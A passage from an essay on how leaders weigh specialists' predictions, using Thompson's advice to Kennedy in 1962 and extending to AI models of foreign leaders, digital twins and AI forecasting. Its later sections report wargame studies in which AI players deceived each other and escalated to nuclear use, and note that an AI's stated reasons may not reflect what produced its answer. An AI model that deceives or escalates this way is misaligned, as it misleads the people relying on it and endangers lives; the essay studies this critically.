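Asking worked much better than imagining. The more useful result for judging Thompson is that people who asked about half the statements improved on that half but did no better on the rest than people who had asked nothing. The researchers had chosen unrelated statements, and they point out that insight into one matter carries over to another only as far as the two are connected.

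Thompson had spent years asking Khrushchev questions, mostly about Berlin. On October 27, Kennedy had to judge whether Khrushchev would drop a public demand about Turkey in return for a pledge on Cuba. As far as the record shows, Thompson had never asked Khrushchev anything similar. His knowledge could still help if Khrushchev behaved the same way from one dispute to the next, and Khrushchev's habit of looking for a way to hide a retreat probably did carry over. But Khrushchev's aims in Berlin were a much weaker guide to what he would accept in the Caribbean.

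The comparison with couples is limited because adversaries may lie. A husband in a psychology experiment has no reason to lie about whether he likes opera, but Khrushchev had reasons to hide things, as his farewell talk with Thompson showed. Asking an adversary is still worthwhile, since Robert Kennedy learned from a single conversation with Dobrynin that Turkey was on the ambassador's mind, but the answers need checking.

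Another of the experiments shows how acquaintance affects confidence. Participants predicted either a partner's or a stranger's opinions on 21 statements. Left to their own methods, those judging a stranger got an average of 3.40 exactly right and believed they had 8.30 right, while those judging a partner got 4.64 and believed they had 13.43. Those judging a partner also did better on a looser measure, the correlation between predicted and actual answers, so knowing the person did help. But it added only about one exactly correct answer, while adding about five to the number they believed were correct.

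*Through a Looking Glass Darkly*, a review by Epley and Eyal, adds that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using a method that works. In the experiment with the 104 couples, confidence was almost unrelated to the number of correct answers. A president should therefore give little weight to how sure a specialist sounds.

### Turning a prediction into a probability

Even a modestly accurate prediction is worth something, and there is a standard rule for working out how much. It is a form of Bayes' theorem:

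posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 0.20 means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The prior odds are the odds a listener would give before hearing the adviser, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the adviser makes a given prediction when it is true as when it is false.

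The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody measured these things in 1962. Suppose Kennedy thinks there is a 20% chance that Khrushchev will settle for a pledge on Cuba alone. His adviser says Khrushchev will. In similar situations, the adviser makes this prediction 70% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false.

1. The prior odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.
2. The likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.30 = 2.33.
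3. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.
4. The posterior probability is 0.58/1.58 = 0.37.

In a hundred such crises, the other leader would settle in 20, and the adviser would correctly predict 14 of those settlements. The leader would refuse in the other 80, and the adviser would wrongly predict a settlement in 24 of them. So the adviser would predict a settlement 38 times and be right 14 times, or about 37% of the time.

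Many people find this surprisingly low for an adviser who seems fairly reliable. It is low because refusals were four times as common, which gave him many more chances to be wrong. The same prediction would raise a prior of 0.50 to 0.70, but a prior of 0.05 only to 0.11. So a disagreement about how much to trust the adviser may really be about the prior. On October 27 Kennedy started with a low one because he thought a leader could hardly take back a demand made publicly. Someone else might have started higher, because Khrushchev had let every deadline on Berlin pass.

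We can put the results of Green and Armstrong's experiments into the same terms if we make some rough assumptions. If a random guess is right 28% of the time, there are about three and a half possible decisions on average. We also assume that these decisions are equally likely, that wrong guesses are spread evenly among the wrong ones, and that a random guess was about as likely to be right in the role-players' nine conflicts as in the experts' eight.

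| Forecaster | Right | Approximate likelihood ratio | A prior of 0.20 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29% | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| Experts | 32% | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| Adviser in the example | Assumed | 2.33 | 0.37 |
| Role-playing groups | 60% | 3.9 | 0.49 |

So the adviser in the example is already much better than the experts in the study. This assumption favors the specialist, though it may be fair for someone who had known Khrushchev for five years.

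The likelihood ratio depends as much on false alarms as on successes. An adviser who always says that the other leader is looking for a way out will be right whenever that is true, but his prediction gives no information because he would have made it anyway. This is a concern with Thompson, who saw Khrushchev looking for an exit at the Paris summit in 1960, over Berlin in 1961 and over Cuba in 1962. He may have been right each time, but to judge how much weight to give the third reading, Kennedy would have needed to know whether Thompson ever concluded that Khrushchev did not want an exit.

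Vague predictions also deserve less weight than definite ones. Thompson told Kennedy that there was "still a chance". An adviser might say this in 95% of the cases where the other leader was about to settle and in 80% of the cases where he was not. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.2, which would raise Kennedy's estimate from 0.20 to 0.23.

Thompson also explained his prediction to Kennedy: Khrushchev could tell his own side he had saved Cuba. Kennedy could judge that argument for himself, whatever he thought of Thompson's record, so it could move him further than Thompson's opinion alone. But Kennedy had to avoid counting the same evidence twice, because Thompson relied largely on the two letters, which Kennedy had read. If Kennedy had already taken the first letter into account in arriving at 0.20, only what Thompson added to it should have moved him.

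In practice nobody knows a specialist's likelihood ratio precisely. Suppose a researcher scored twenty comparable forecasts by one specialist and found the same rates as in the example, with seven correct predictions for ten events that happened and three false alarms for ten that did not. By the usual statistical calculation, the true ratio could lie anywhere from about 0.8 to 6.5, so a prior of 0.20 could end up anywhere from 0.17 to 0.62. Thompson had made about five forecasts on Berlin that anyone can check, and they were not all about the same kind of decision.

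### When the chances are good enough

Whether a probability of 0.37 is high enough to act on depends on what the leader stands to gain and lose. Call the probability that an option works p, the gain if it works b, and the cost if it fails c. Both b and c are measured against the best thing the leader could do instead. Trying the option is worthwhile on average if pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which is the same as

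p > c/(b + c)

If b is 9 and c is 1, the threshold is 0.10. The prior of 0.20 exceeds it, so Kennedy could send the letter without hearing from Thompson. If b is 1 and c is 9, the threshold is 0.90, and 0.37 is well below it. To get from 0.20 to 0.90, he would need an adviser with a likelihood ratio of 36, such as one who predicts a settlement 72% of the time when it is coming and only 2% of the time when it is not. Nothing in the research on expert forecasting suggests that anyone predicts this accurately.

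Advice can change a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. In the example, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.37 when the adviser predicts a settlement and falls to just under 0.10 when he predicts a refusal. His advice is therefore useful only if the threshold lies between those two values. With b at 9 and c at 1, predicting a settlement makes no difference, and predicting a refusal is only just enough to reverse the decision.

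The formula is still useful when failure could mean nuclear war, because what counts is how much danger an option adds compared with the alternative. If the alternative were safe, c would be so large that no option would ever pass. But on October 27 Kennedy risked war if he bombed Cuba, if he waited, and perhaps if he agreed to a public trade and Khrushchev then asked for more. A letter added much less danger than an air strike.

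A fallback reduces c, the loss if the attempt fails, so the leader can rely less on the specialist. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure without a fallback means a loss of 9, because the leader would have to attack. The threshold for the probability of success is then 0.90. If a fallback limits the loss to a few days' delay, worth 0.25, the threshold drops to 0.20, which the prior in the example just reaches. With the adviser's "yes", the leader could accept a loss of up to 0.58. He no longer needs an exact reading of the adversary, and can use a specialist whose accuracy nobody has measured.

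However, the fallback must still be available if the first attempt fails. A trade offered after all the missiles were ready might have required larger US concessions or might no longer have been possible, so the demand to halt work on them mattered.

If the adversary learns that a better offer is waiting, he has less reason to accept the first one, and p falls. If learning of the fallback cut Khrushchev's chance of settling from 0.20 to 0.10, the letter would no longer be worth sending even at the lower cost. This was essentially Thompson's argument against any sign of a trade, and a good reason to keep the plan for U Thant secret.

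A single specialist's prediction can therefore be strong enough to justify one decision and too weak to justify another on the same day. If the letter failed, Kennedy could follow it with a better offer, but nothing could have undone the deaths from the strike on an anti-aircraft site that Thompson also favored. The strike required much more confidence in his prediction. Kennedy could sensibly try the letter and hold back from the strike without thinking less of Thompson.

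### When colleagues repeat the specialist

By late afternoon Kennedy was hearing from several people that Khrushchev might go back to his first offer. People naturally find a view more believable when three or four capable people hold it, and sometimes they are right to. If two advisers in the example had reached their predictions independently, Kennedy could multiply his odds by 2.33 twice, which would raise his probability from 0.20 to 0.58. With three independent advisers, it would rise to 0.76.

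But if the second and third advisers simply trust the first, they will predict a settlement whenever he does, whether or not one is coming. Their predictions then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of a settlement stays at 0.37. A president who mistakes their predictions for independent evidence will put it above 0.75.

People who borrow a specialist's view rarely say so, which makes it easy to mistake their agreement for independent evidence. Robert Kennedy, for example, was using Thompson's argument when he finally persuaded the president to send the letter. In 1990 Mubarak and King Hussein both told Bush that Iraq would not invade Kuwait, but their assurances were weaker evidence than two independent judgments if both men were passing on what Saddam wanted them to believe.

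Most real cases of agreement fall between full independence and repetition. Bundy had been arguing since the morning for answering the first letter, before Thompson defended the idea, so he was not copying Thompson. But he had read the same letters, and would probably have made the same mistake if they were misleading. A colleague's agreement also counts for something if the colleague can spot an error and is willing to say so. Bundy's support would have been more informative if he had known enough about Khrushchev to disagree with Thompson.

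It is useful for a leader to ask a second adviser what his view is based on, and whether he would hold it if the specialist had said nothing. It may be better still to ask for his view before the specialist speaks. Kennedy sometimes left the room, which may have encouraged his advisers to talk more freely, but they still heard one another.

Discussion may not correct an error that everyone shares. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Kertzer and co-authors, reports experiments in which psychological biases that push people toward conflict persisted when people decided in groups. Adding people to a discussion helps most when they bring different information.

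### How people weigh advice

In laboratory studies, people usually give advice too little weight. In a typical experiment, such as one Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published in 2000, a participant estimates something like the year of a historical event, then sees an adviser's estimate and may change his own. Participants often move only about a third of the way toward the adviser, although moving halfway would usually bring them closer to the truth. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for someone else's.

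Kennedy's treatment of Thompson looks a little like this. Kennedy knew exactly why he thought Khrushchev would insist on removing the missiles from Turkey, while much of what Thompson knew was in Thompson's memory. But the laboratory task is easier than Kennedy's because two estimates of a date can be averaged. There was no halfway point between answering Khrushchev's first letter and accepting the terms of his second, although Kennedy managed to do some of both.

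People can also defer too much, or to the wrong person. Jost and Kertzer (in an article described on CWP's *Armies and Influence*, 2023) ran two experiments on whom the American public trusts about foreign policy. The public deferred to people with more experience, and especially to people from institutions it esteems, even when the institution's skills had little to do with the issue. It might, for example, defer to a retired general on a trade dispute.

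Leaders also have to allow for advisers who want a particular outcome. Randall Calvert, a political scientist, showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. To illustrate with the numbers used above, suppose b and c are equal, so the threshold is 0.50, and the starting probability is again 0.20. The adviser who is right 70% of the time can only raise the probability to 0.37 or lower it to about 0.10. Neither changes the decision, so Kennedy gains nothing by asking him.

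Now suppose Kennedy asks a man who distrusts the Soviets and hardly ever predicts that they will settle. He predicts a settlement 40% of the time when they will settle and 5% of the time when they won't. He misses most settlements, but when he does predict one, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the probability of a settlement rises to 0.67. He would predict one in only about one case in eight, and in that case Kennedy should change his mind. The prediction carries so much weight because it goes against what the man usually believes.

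By this logic Kennedy had some reason to discount Thompson's prediction that Khrushchev would settle without a trade, because Thompson opposed the trade and the prediction supported his position. The same prediction would have been more persuasive from Lyndon Johnson or Ball, who were ready to accept the trade. Thompson might have reached the same view without any preference about Turkey, but nobody in the room, perhaps not even Thompson, could be sure of that.

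Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, looked for such leanings in transcripts and minutes of 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, with 1,134 participants. They estimated how hawkish each person was, meaning how inclined to favor force, from facts such as party, education and military service. They used a statistical model trained on surveys of the views of Cold War officials and experts.

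In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the president's contributions sought information or opinions from others, and participants disagreed openly in 64% of them. The advice depended a good deal on who gave it. In another sample, advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely than those at the 20th to recommend using or threatening force or otherwise confronting an adversary. Presidents made more decisions to confront adversaries when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for differences between presidents.

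The study also found that doves talked more about the adversary's interests, which it measured by counting words such as "China, communist, Soviet, USSR, Vietnam". This count shows who mentioned the adversary but doesn't measure whether what they said was true. The method also doesn't capture an adviser's own opinions, since it would rate Thompson by his background and career, whatever he said about destroying missile sites.

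The same four researchers, Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub, have since argued in *The Role of Advisors* (2025) that leaders depend on advisers for information and analysis but also design their decision-making to limit the advisers' influence. That describes Kennedy fairly well. He let the ExComm argue for hours but settled his secret arrangements with only a few people.

Leaders may also choose advisers for reasons other than accuracy. In Malis's (2023) formal model, a leader picks officials by how hawkish they are and how likely they are to criticize him in public. The officials inform him privately about a crisis, but an independent one can also embarrass him if he ignores the advice. A president might therefore go along with a respected specialist partly to avoid being accused later of overruling the person who knew best.

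Schub presented early, slightly worrying findings on which advisers get their way in SRH's talk *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), which used recommendations from a random sample of more than 2,000 presidential discussions. Hawkish advisers had more influence, and so did those who put in more effort before a meeting, but these were mostly different people. Others, especially conservative presidents, deferred to hawks. More experience brought no additional influence.

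If that holds up, presidents have not given extra weight to their longest-serving advisers, and Green and Armstrong would roughly agree with that choice. But they have given extra weight to hawks, and there is no evidence here that hawks predict an adversary better. Thompson is hard to classify as a hawk or a dove, because on October 27 he was asking Kennedy to use more force against the Soviets while telling him that Khrushchev could still be talked into a settlement.

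## How AI models of foreign leaders are built and tested

On the evening of October 27, Thompson briefly spoke as the Soviets would, inventing their comments on the Americans. The CIA now has a chatbot that does something similar. According to The New York Times' *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), the agency spent about two years developing it so that analysts could talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. It is an AI leader model, a system built to imitate or predict a particular foreign leader's responses.

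Researchers could check an AI model of a leader much more thoroughly than anyone could check Thompson. They could ask it the same question a thousand times, change one fact, ask again, and compare the answers with what the leader did. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a real leader's decisions in a crisis, so most of the evidence comes from AI copies of ordinary people and from forecasting contests.

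### What the CIA and DARPA have disclosed

The chatbot helps CIA analysts write profiles of foreign leaders from spies' reports and public information. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised it to the newspaper as an application his staff had put into use quickly and cheaply, but he did not mention its accuracy. Nover notes in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the agency gave no other details, such as what technology the chatbot uses or whether contractors worked on it.

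It is therefore unclear whether the virtual leaders draw on secret intelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that an earlier CIA tool resembling ChatGPT used only unclassified, public or commercially available material. Access to secret intelligence matters because Burns, who ran the agency while it built the chatbot, judged Putin correctly in 2021 with the help of such intelligence on Russian war plans. A chatbot that had only Putin's speeches would have evidence more like that of the scholars who doubted the invasion.

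Burns's successor, John Ratcliffe, wants the agency to adopt AI faster. He said it "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" to new technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). He was talking about AI in general, not the leader chatbot.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the Pentagon, has a more ambitious plan. Its December 2024 notice, *Theory of Mind*, called for ways to predict adversaries' behavior and find better means of deterring or rewarding them. DARPA wanted to break an adversary's strategy into a few basic components and track how the mix changed over time. Khrushchev changed his terms twice between October 25 and October 28, so a model that assumed a fixed strategy would have missed those changes, which were the most important part of the crisis.

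DARPA opened the program to bids on February 6, 2025, under a new name, Kallisti. In the solicitation, *Kallisti* (2025), the agency asks for a model of what the adversary believes about the situation, what he sees as risks and rewards, and how he plans to get what he wants. Human experts are to work with the algorithms to explore possible courses of action in simulations.

The program lasts 30 months, in stages of 12, 6 and 12 months, and each team must meet DARPA's targets to continue. The agency put some of the details in an addendum that companies had to request. Keller (2025), in *Wanted*, reports that proposals were due on April 4, 2025, and that DARPA expected to award several contracts. A team that started that day would finish in October 2027 at the earliest.

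DARPA also funds research on how decision-makers' personal traits affect their decisions. CoVar (2026), a contractor, announced an award for this research in April 2026, but the work aims to fit AI systems to their users, not to predict adversaries.

Rozi (2025) writes in *Vannevar Engineering Case Study* that his firm's AI agents simulated an adversary during Talisman Sabre 25, a large American-Australian military exercise, and predicted four scenarios that then occurred. He does not say how many predictions they made, so their accuracy is unknown. If they made two hundred, for example, the four successes might mean only that the agents had listed most of the possibilities.

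### Instructing a model to speak as the leader

The simplest design uses a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word and can follow written instructions. The builder does not change the model itself. To make a virtual Khrushchev, the builder would:

1. Write a persona, a description of the man to imitate, with his biography, position and aims.
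2. Add his statements, such as the two October letters and Thompson's cables on their conversations.
3. Describe the situation and ask what he will do.
4. Repeat the question many times and count how often the model gives each answer.

The output is a reply in Khrushchev's voice, or a choice between options with a rough probability attached.

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) applies this design to real politicians. The researchers built each persona from a summary of the politician's Wikipedia article or from a list of attributes such as age, country and party. They gave the model the proposal and speeches from the debate, and it returned a vote, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. In some runs they replaced the real speeches with invented ones that argued the opposite side. This is a useful check because a persona's vote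 reveals little about the politician if it simply follows the speeches.

The models often mentioned the politician's national party and European group in their explanations. Relying on these may work well in a parliament where members mostly vote with their party. But Khrushchev led his party, so Kennedy could not have predicted which letter he would settle for from knowing that he was a Communist. Kent's mock Kremlin staff had the same trouble predicting Khrushchev.

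The persona can also determine the model's answer in advance. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a wargame in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Each version was run only a few times, and the article does not claim to establish what caused the change.

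This is a serious problem for a leader model, because Kennedy wanted Thompson to tell him the leader's aim. A builder who shared Thompson's view that the missiles were about Berlin would write it into the persona. The virtual Khrushchev would then talk about Berlin, and the builder might take this as confirmation of that view.

### Training the model further on his words

The builder can instead continue the model's training on the leader's own material, a process called fine-tuning. The builder collects many examples of what people said to the leader and how he replied, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make his actual words more probable. The fine-tuned model no longer needs a long file with each question, and it usually imitates the leader's style better.

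Tests of these models also tend to measure style. *Point of Order* (2025), a study of models that imitate real speakers in civic meetings, uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts things the speaker said that were not in its training material. A model that gave each of the speaker's words a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. The study also measures how often a classifier, a program trained to tell that speaker from the others, identifies the generated speech as that speaker's.

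A model could score very well on both measures and still be useless for predicting a decision. A model trained on Khrushchev's speeches would probably produce convincing threats to sign a separate treaty with East Germany, but it would have no record that he kept putting the treaty off unless its training material also covered what he did after the speeches.

Training on decisions instead of speeches would avoid this, but a leader makes few decisions that resemble the one in question, so the model would have very little to learn from.

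### Fitting beliefs and payoffs to past decisions

Kallisti's description suggests a more explicit design, in which the builder lists the leader's options and assigns numbers to how much he values each outcome and how likely he thinks it is. The builder assumes that the leader usually picks the option with the best expected result, then adjusts the numbers until the model reproduces his past choices. For a new situation, the model gives the probability that he will choose each option, along with the numbers used to calculate it, so a critic can dispute each number separately.

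Suppose that on October 28 Khrushchev could withdraw the missiles in return for the pledge on Cuba, which was worth C to him, or hold out. If he held out, he expected an American attack with probability q and a loss of L. Otherwise he would get the pledge and the removal of the missiles in Turkey, worth C + T. Withdrawing was the better choice if

C > (1 − q)(C + T) − qL, which is the same as q > T/(C + T + L)

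These two invented versions of Khrushchev both withdraw:

| | Value of pledge (C) | Value of Turkey (T) | Loss if attacked (L) | Withdraws if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares little about Turkey | 4 | 2 | 14 | 0.10 |
| Cares a great deal about Turkey | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0.40 |

If Khrushchev cared little about Turkey, a slight fear of attack would have been enough to make him withdraw, and Kennedy could have kept quiet about the Jupiter missiles there, as Thompson advised. If Khrushchev cared a great deal, Kennedy would have needed much more pressure or a concession. Khrushchev's withdrawal fits both possibilities. So does his October 27 demand, since in either case he would have asked for the missiles' removal while he thought an attack unlikely. A model builder could choose between the two only by knowing how likely Khrushchev thought an attack was, and the Presidium notes contain no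 numerical estimate.

Researchers could generate more decisions by having language models play the leaders, but this changes what they are measuring. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports such estimates from a bargaining game about Greenland in which AI players choose among eight actions. The researchers warn that the estimates describe a particular model with a particular role prompt, not any state or real leader's psychology. They had no human players in the same game to compare with the models.

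### How well AI copies predict ordinary people

Researchers have tested AI copies of people by checking them against those people's real answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The researchers have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic, giving it what each person had said but not that person's answers to the test questions.

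| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the money games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice in the games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Copy given demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Copy given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Copy given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 0.24 |
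| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

People matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so using interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between copies based on demographics and that 79.5% benchmark. When the researchers removed 80% of each interview, the copies' accuracy fell only to 67.1%.

The money games are the part of the study most like a leader's decision, because each choice affects both the person who makes it and someone else. The extra information did not help at all in these games. The copies behaved more like textbook profit-maximizers than the participants did. The fine-tuned model had a smaller error, but that was because it predicted nearly the same choice for everyone. Its high score on the survey is also hard to reproduce for a leader, since nobody else has answered the question Khrushchev faced.

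A larger set of tests gave worse results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. They gave each digital twin, an AI copy of a particular person, that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy was one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, copies given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, so the twins scored only about 0.12 above chance.

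The twins' answers correlated with the people's at about 0.20 on average, compared with 0.08 for the model that knew nothing about the people. On a yes-or-no question that divided both people and twins evenly, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that a twin matched its person 60% of the time. In the terms used for Thompson, the twin's "yes" would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a prior probability of 0.20 to 0.27. That is a little better than the experts in Green and Armstrong's study and much worse than the adviser in the earlier example.

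Earlier results with similar digital twins had looked better. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from the same set of more than 500 answers reached 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects tested. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, explains that a model can do well on average without learning anything about the individual. Most people score near the middle, so a model that always guesses near the middle will usually be close.

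The two main studies disagree about how much of this problem remains. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to the model's generic answers than to those of the people they copied. Park and colleagues found the reverse for copies built from both interviews and surveys, which matched the person 73% of the time and the generic answer 64% of the time. The newer model and the interviews may explain some of the difference. The studies also asked different questions. Peng and colleagues wrote many new ones on subjects far from the original survey, and a leader in a crisis also faces something new.

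Peng and colleagues also found that twins did worse on political questions, and better for political moderates than for other people. This is a bad sign for copies of foreign leaders, few of whom are typical people. Cohen (2026) makes a similar objection in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, arguing that even a model that could mirror human decision-making in a wargame would not capture how weird individual people are.

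An intelligence agency would have some advantages over these researchers, since it can collect decades of material on what one man did as well as what he said. But the researchers' participants had agreed to be interviewed and, unlike Khrushchev, had little reason to lie.

### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

AI systems have done much better at predicting events in the news. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On September 5, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won for the first time in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and AI systems also came second and fifth. The newspaper adds that a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute found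 AI systems level with superforecasters, the people with the best records in such contests.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is a little more cautious. Its writer, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the systems are now close to human performance but compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. He had doubted the systems a year earlier and changed his mind partly because they can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read Amharic election results in files from Ethiopia's election board.

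Governments have started to use these forecasters. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British company, has worked for the British government. A system like this might well have warned of trouble over Cuba in 1962 if the news had contained enough signs. But much of its skill comes from finding how often similar events have happened before, and precedent had misled Kent's analysts. It might still have done better than the analysts by giving a probability and changing it as reports came in.

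Kennedy also needed answers to conditional questions about what Khrushchev would do if Kennedy answered the first letter, and what he would do if Kennedy accepted the second. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article. The experts the writer consulted thought the systems had probably improved but were still behind the best human forecasters.

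Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a leader's action would cause. Presidents tend to offer concessions when a crisis is already dangerous, so a system trained on past crises might predict that war is more likely after a concession. That would not show that concessions cause war. An AI leader model has to predict the effect of an action the president has not yet taken, and tournament results are weak evidence that it can.

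### Why leader models are so hard to test

The best test would compare a model's predictions with what its leader then did in many crises, but few leaders have faced many. Khrushchev's main confrontations with the United States were over Berlin, the U-2 and Cuba. The earlier calculation showed that even twenty scored forecasts would leave the likelihood ratio very uncertain.

Researchers could also score a model's predictions of hundreds of ordinary decisions, such as whether a leader will attend a summit or dismiss a minister. This would at least expose a bad model. But the experiment with couples suggests that a model that predicts these decisions well may be no better at predicting who will back down in a nuclear crisis.

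The correct answer can also be hard to establish. Khrushchev publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiters on October 27, but outsiders had no good evidence of whether he would have settled for less until the Presidium notes emerged decades later. Testing a model against a leader's public statements would reward it for repeating his bluffs.

Old crises could help with both problems, since historians know how they ended and have some of the private records, but the models' training text covers them too. Large language models have learned from the ExComm transcripts, the memoirs and sixty years of argument about the Cuban missile crisis. If someone gives a model Khrushchev's two letters and it predicts that he will withdraw the missiles, it may be reproducing the outcome from its training text.

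Peng and colleagues saw signs of this in their tests. People often keep a preselected option, and the twins showed this effect strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one. This suggests that the model had reproduced the published result instead of predicting behavior.

Disguising the crisis, as Green and Armstrong did, would not help much, because a disguise good enough to hide the case would also hide the facts about Khrushchev that the model is supposed to use. Asking how Khrushchev would have responded to a choice Kennedy did not make avoids the problem of memory, but nobody knows the right answer. Even the model's general picture of Khrushchev is suspect, because most people who wrote about his character after 1962 knew he had backed down.

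To test a model on the Cuban missile crisis, a builder could train it only on text written before October 1962. It would have far less to learn from than current models do, and any later material that slipped in could spoil the test. In an easier version of this method, forecasting companies give a system a snapshot of the information available on some past date, change its instructions, and run it again on the same question. This works only if the event happened after the model's training ended, so it can help with crises of the past year or so but not with Cuba.

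Some researchers instead study how AI players behave in wargames. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, describes a simulation in which models leading fictional nuclear powers could announce one intention and act on another, and often tried to deceive each other. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, report that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. They argue that such games provide data about language models, not human leaders, and credit Payne with making the same distinction.

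Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no one should guide a crisis response with a wargame that relies on language models unless its builders have made a case for its safety that outsiders can audit. He thinks such a case cannot be made with ordinary benchmarks. By that standard, a high score on surveys or in a forecasting tournament would not be enough to justify a president consulting an AI model of Khrushchev in a crisis.

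The remaining method is to test the model on events that have not happened yet. Metaculus does this to avoid contaminated tests, and an intelligence agency could do the same with living leaders. It would record dated predictions, with probabilities, from the model, its human specialists, and a plain language model that has no file on the leader. All three would answer the same questions under the same conditions, which never happened with Thompson and his colleagues. The agency could keep the results secret and still learn from them, but it might have to wait years for a crisis, and by then the leader might be out of office.

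## How an AI in the specialist's role could mislead a leader

A president may want help from an AI leader model long before an agency has collected enough dated predictions to judge its accuracy. He would then have to decide on other grounds whether to trust it, as Kennedy did with Thompson, whose forecasts nobody had scored. But Thompson had advantages that an AI adviser has only in part. He knew Khrushchev personally, was known to his colleagues, gave reasons they could argue with, and had something to lose.

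### Thompson and the AI adviser

Thompson could ask Khrushchev a question, watch him get angry about Soviet prestige, and ask another. An AI that models a foreign leader has only text, though it can take in far more of it than any diplomat, perhaps including intercepts that no analyst has had time to read. It cannot ask the leader questions, and asking questions was what helped in the experiment with couples. The leader cannot charm the AI in person, but he can still mislead it, because the text it reads includes his lies.

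Thompson's colleagues had read his cables for years, and Kennedy had questioned him about Khrushchev as recently as August, so they knew roughly how he thought and how much he hedged. An AI system could have a much better record on paper, but that record would belong to one version of the system, working under one set of instructions. Developers replace their models often, and a president who consulted the latest one would not know how it reasoned or how much it hedged, even if earlier versions had done well.

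Thompson's best argument was that Khrushchev could claim to have saved Cuba, and Kennedy could compare it with Khrushchev's own letter. An AI system can also give good reasons for its answer, but they may not be what produced it. A moment later it can argue just as fluently for the opposite prediction, which Thompson could also have done, though his colleagues would have noticed.

An AI system loses nothing by being wrong, whereas a nuclear war would probably have killed Thompson, and a bad mistake short of war would have ruined his reputation. This difference matters less than it may seem, because Thompson's stake in the outcome did not stop him from suggesting that Kennedy destroy a missile site and kill its Soviet crew.

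The danger of such an adviser is still mostly hypothetical. The New York Times describes the CIA's chatbot as a tool for analysts and mentions no crisis decision that relied on it, although the agency would be unlikely to disclose one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that American commanders reportedly used an AI system extensively in the war against Iran, but to speed up targeting, not to interpret the thinking of Iran's leaders.

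World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes an exercise in which the writer asked Claude to write a memo from the national security adviser to the president, using only information public by February 26, 2026. The article also reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, worries that people in authority might come to rely on AI so much that they could not make decisions without it. That could happen even if neither the AI nor its makers intended any harm.

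### Honest error

An AI model of a leader can be wrong, and simulated crises suggest that current models may underestimate a leader's willingness to back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the paper on Payne's wargame, reports that none of the models playing the leaders chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. At most they reduced the level of violence. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles six days after Kennedy's speech. A virtual Khrushchev that behaved like these models would have held out, and a president who believed it might have concluded that only an attack could remove the missiles.

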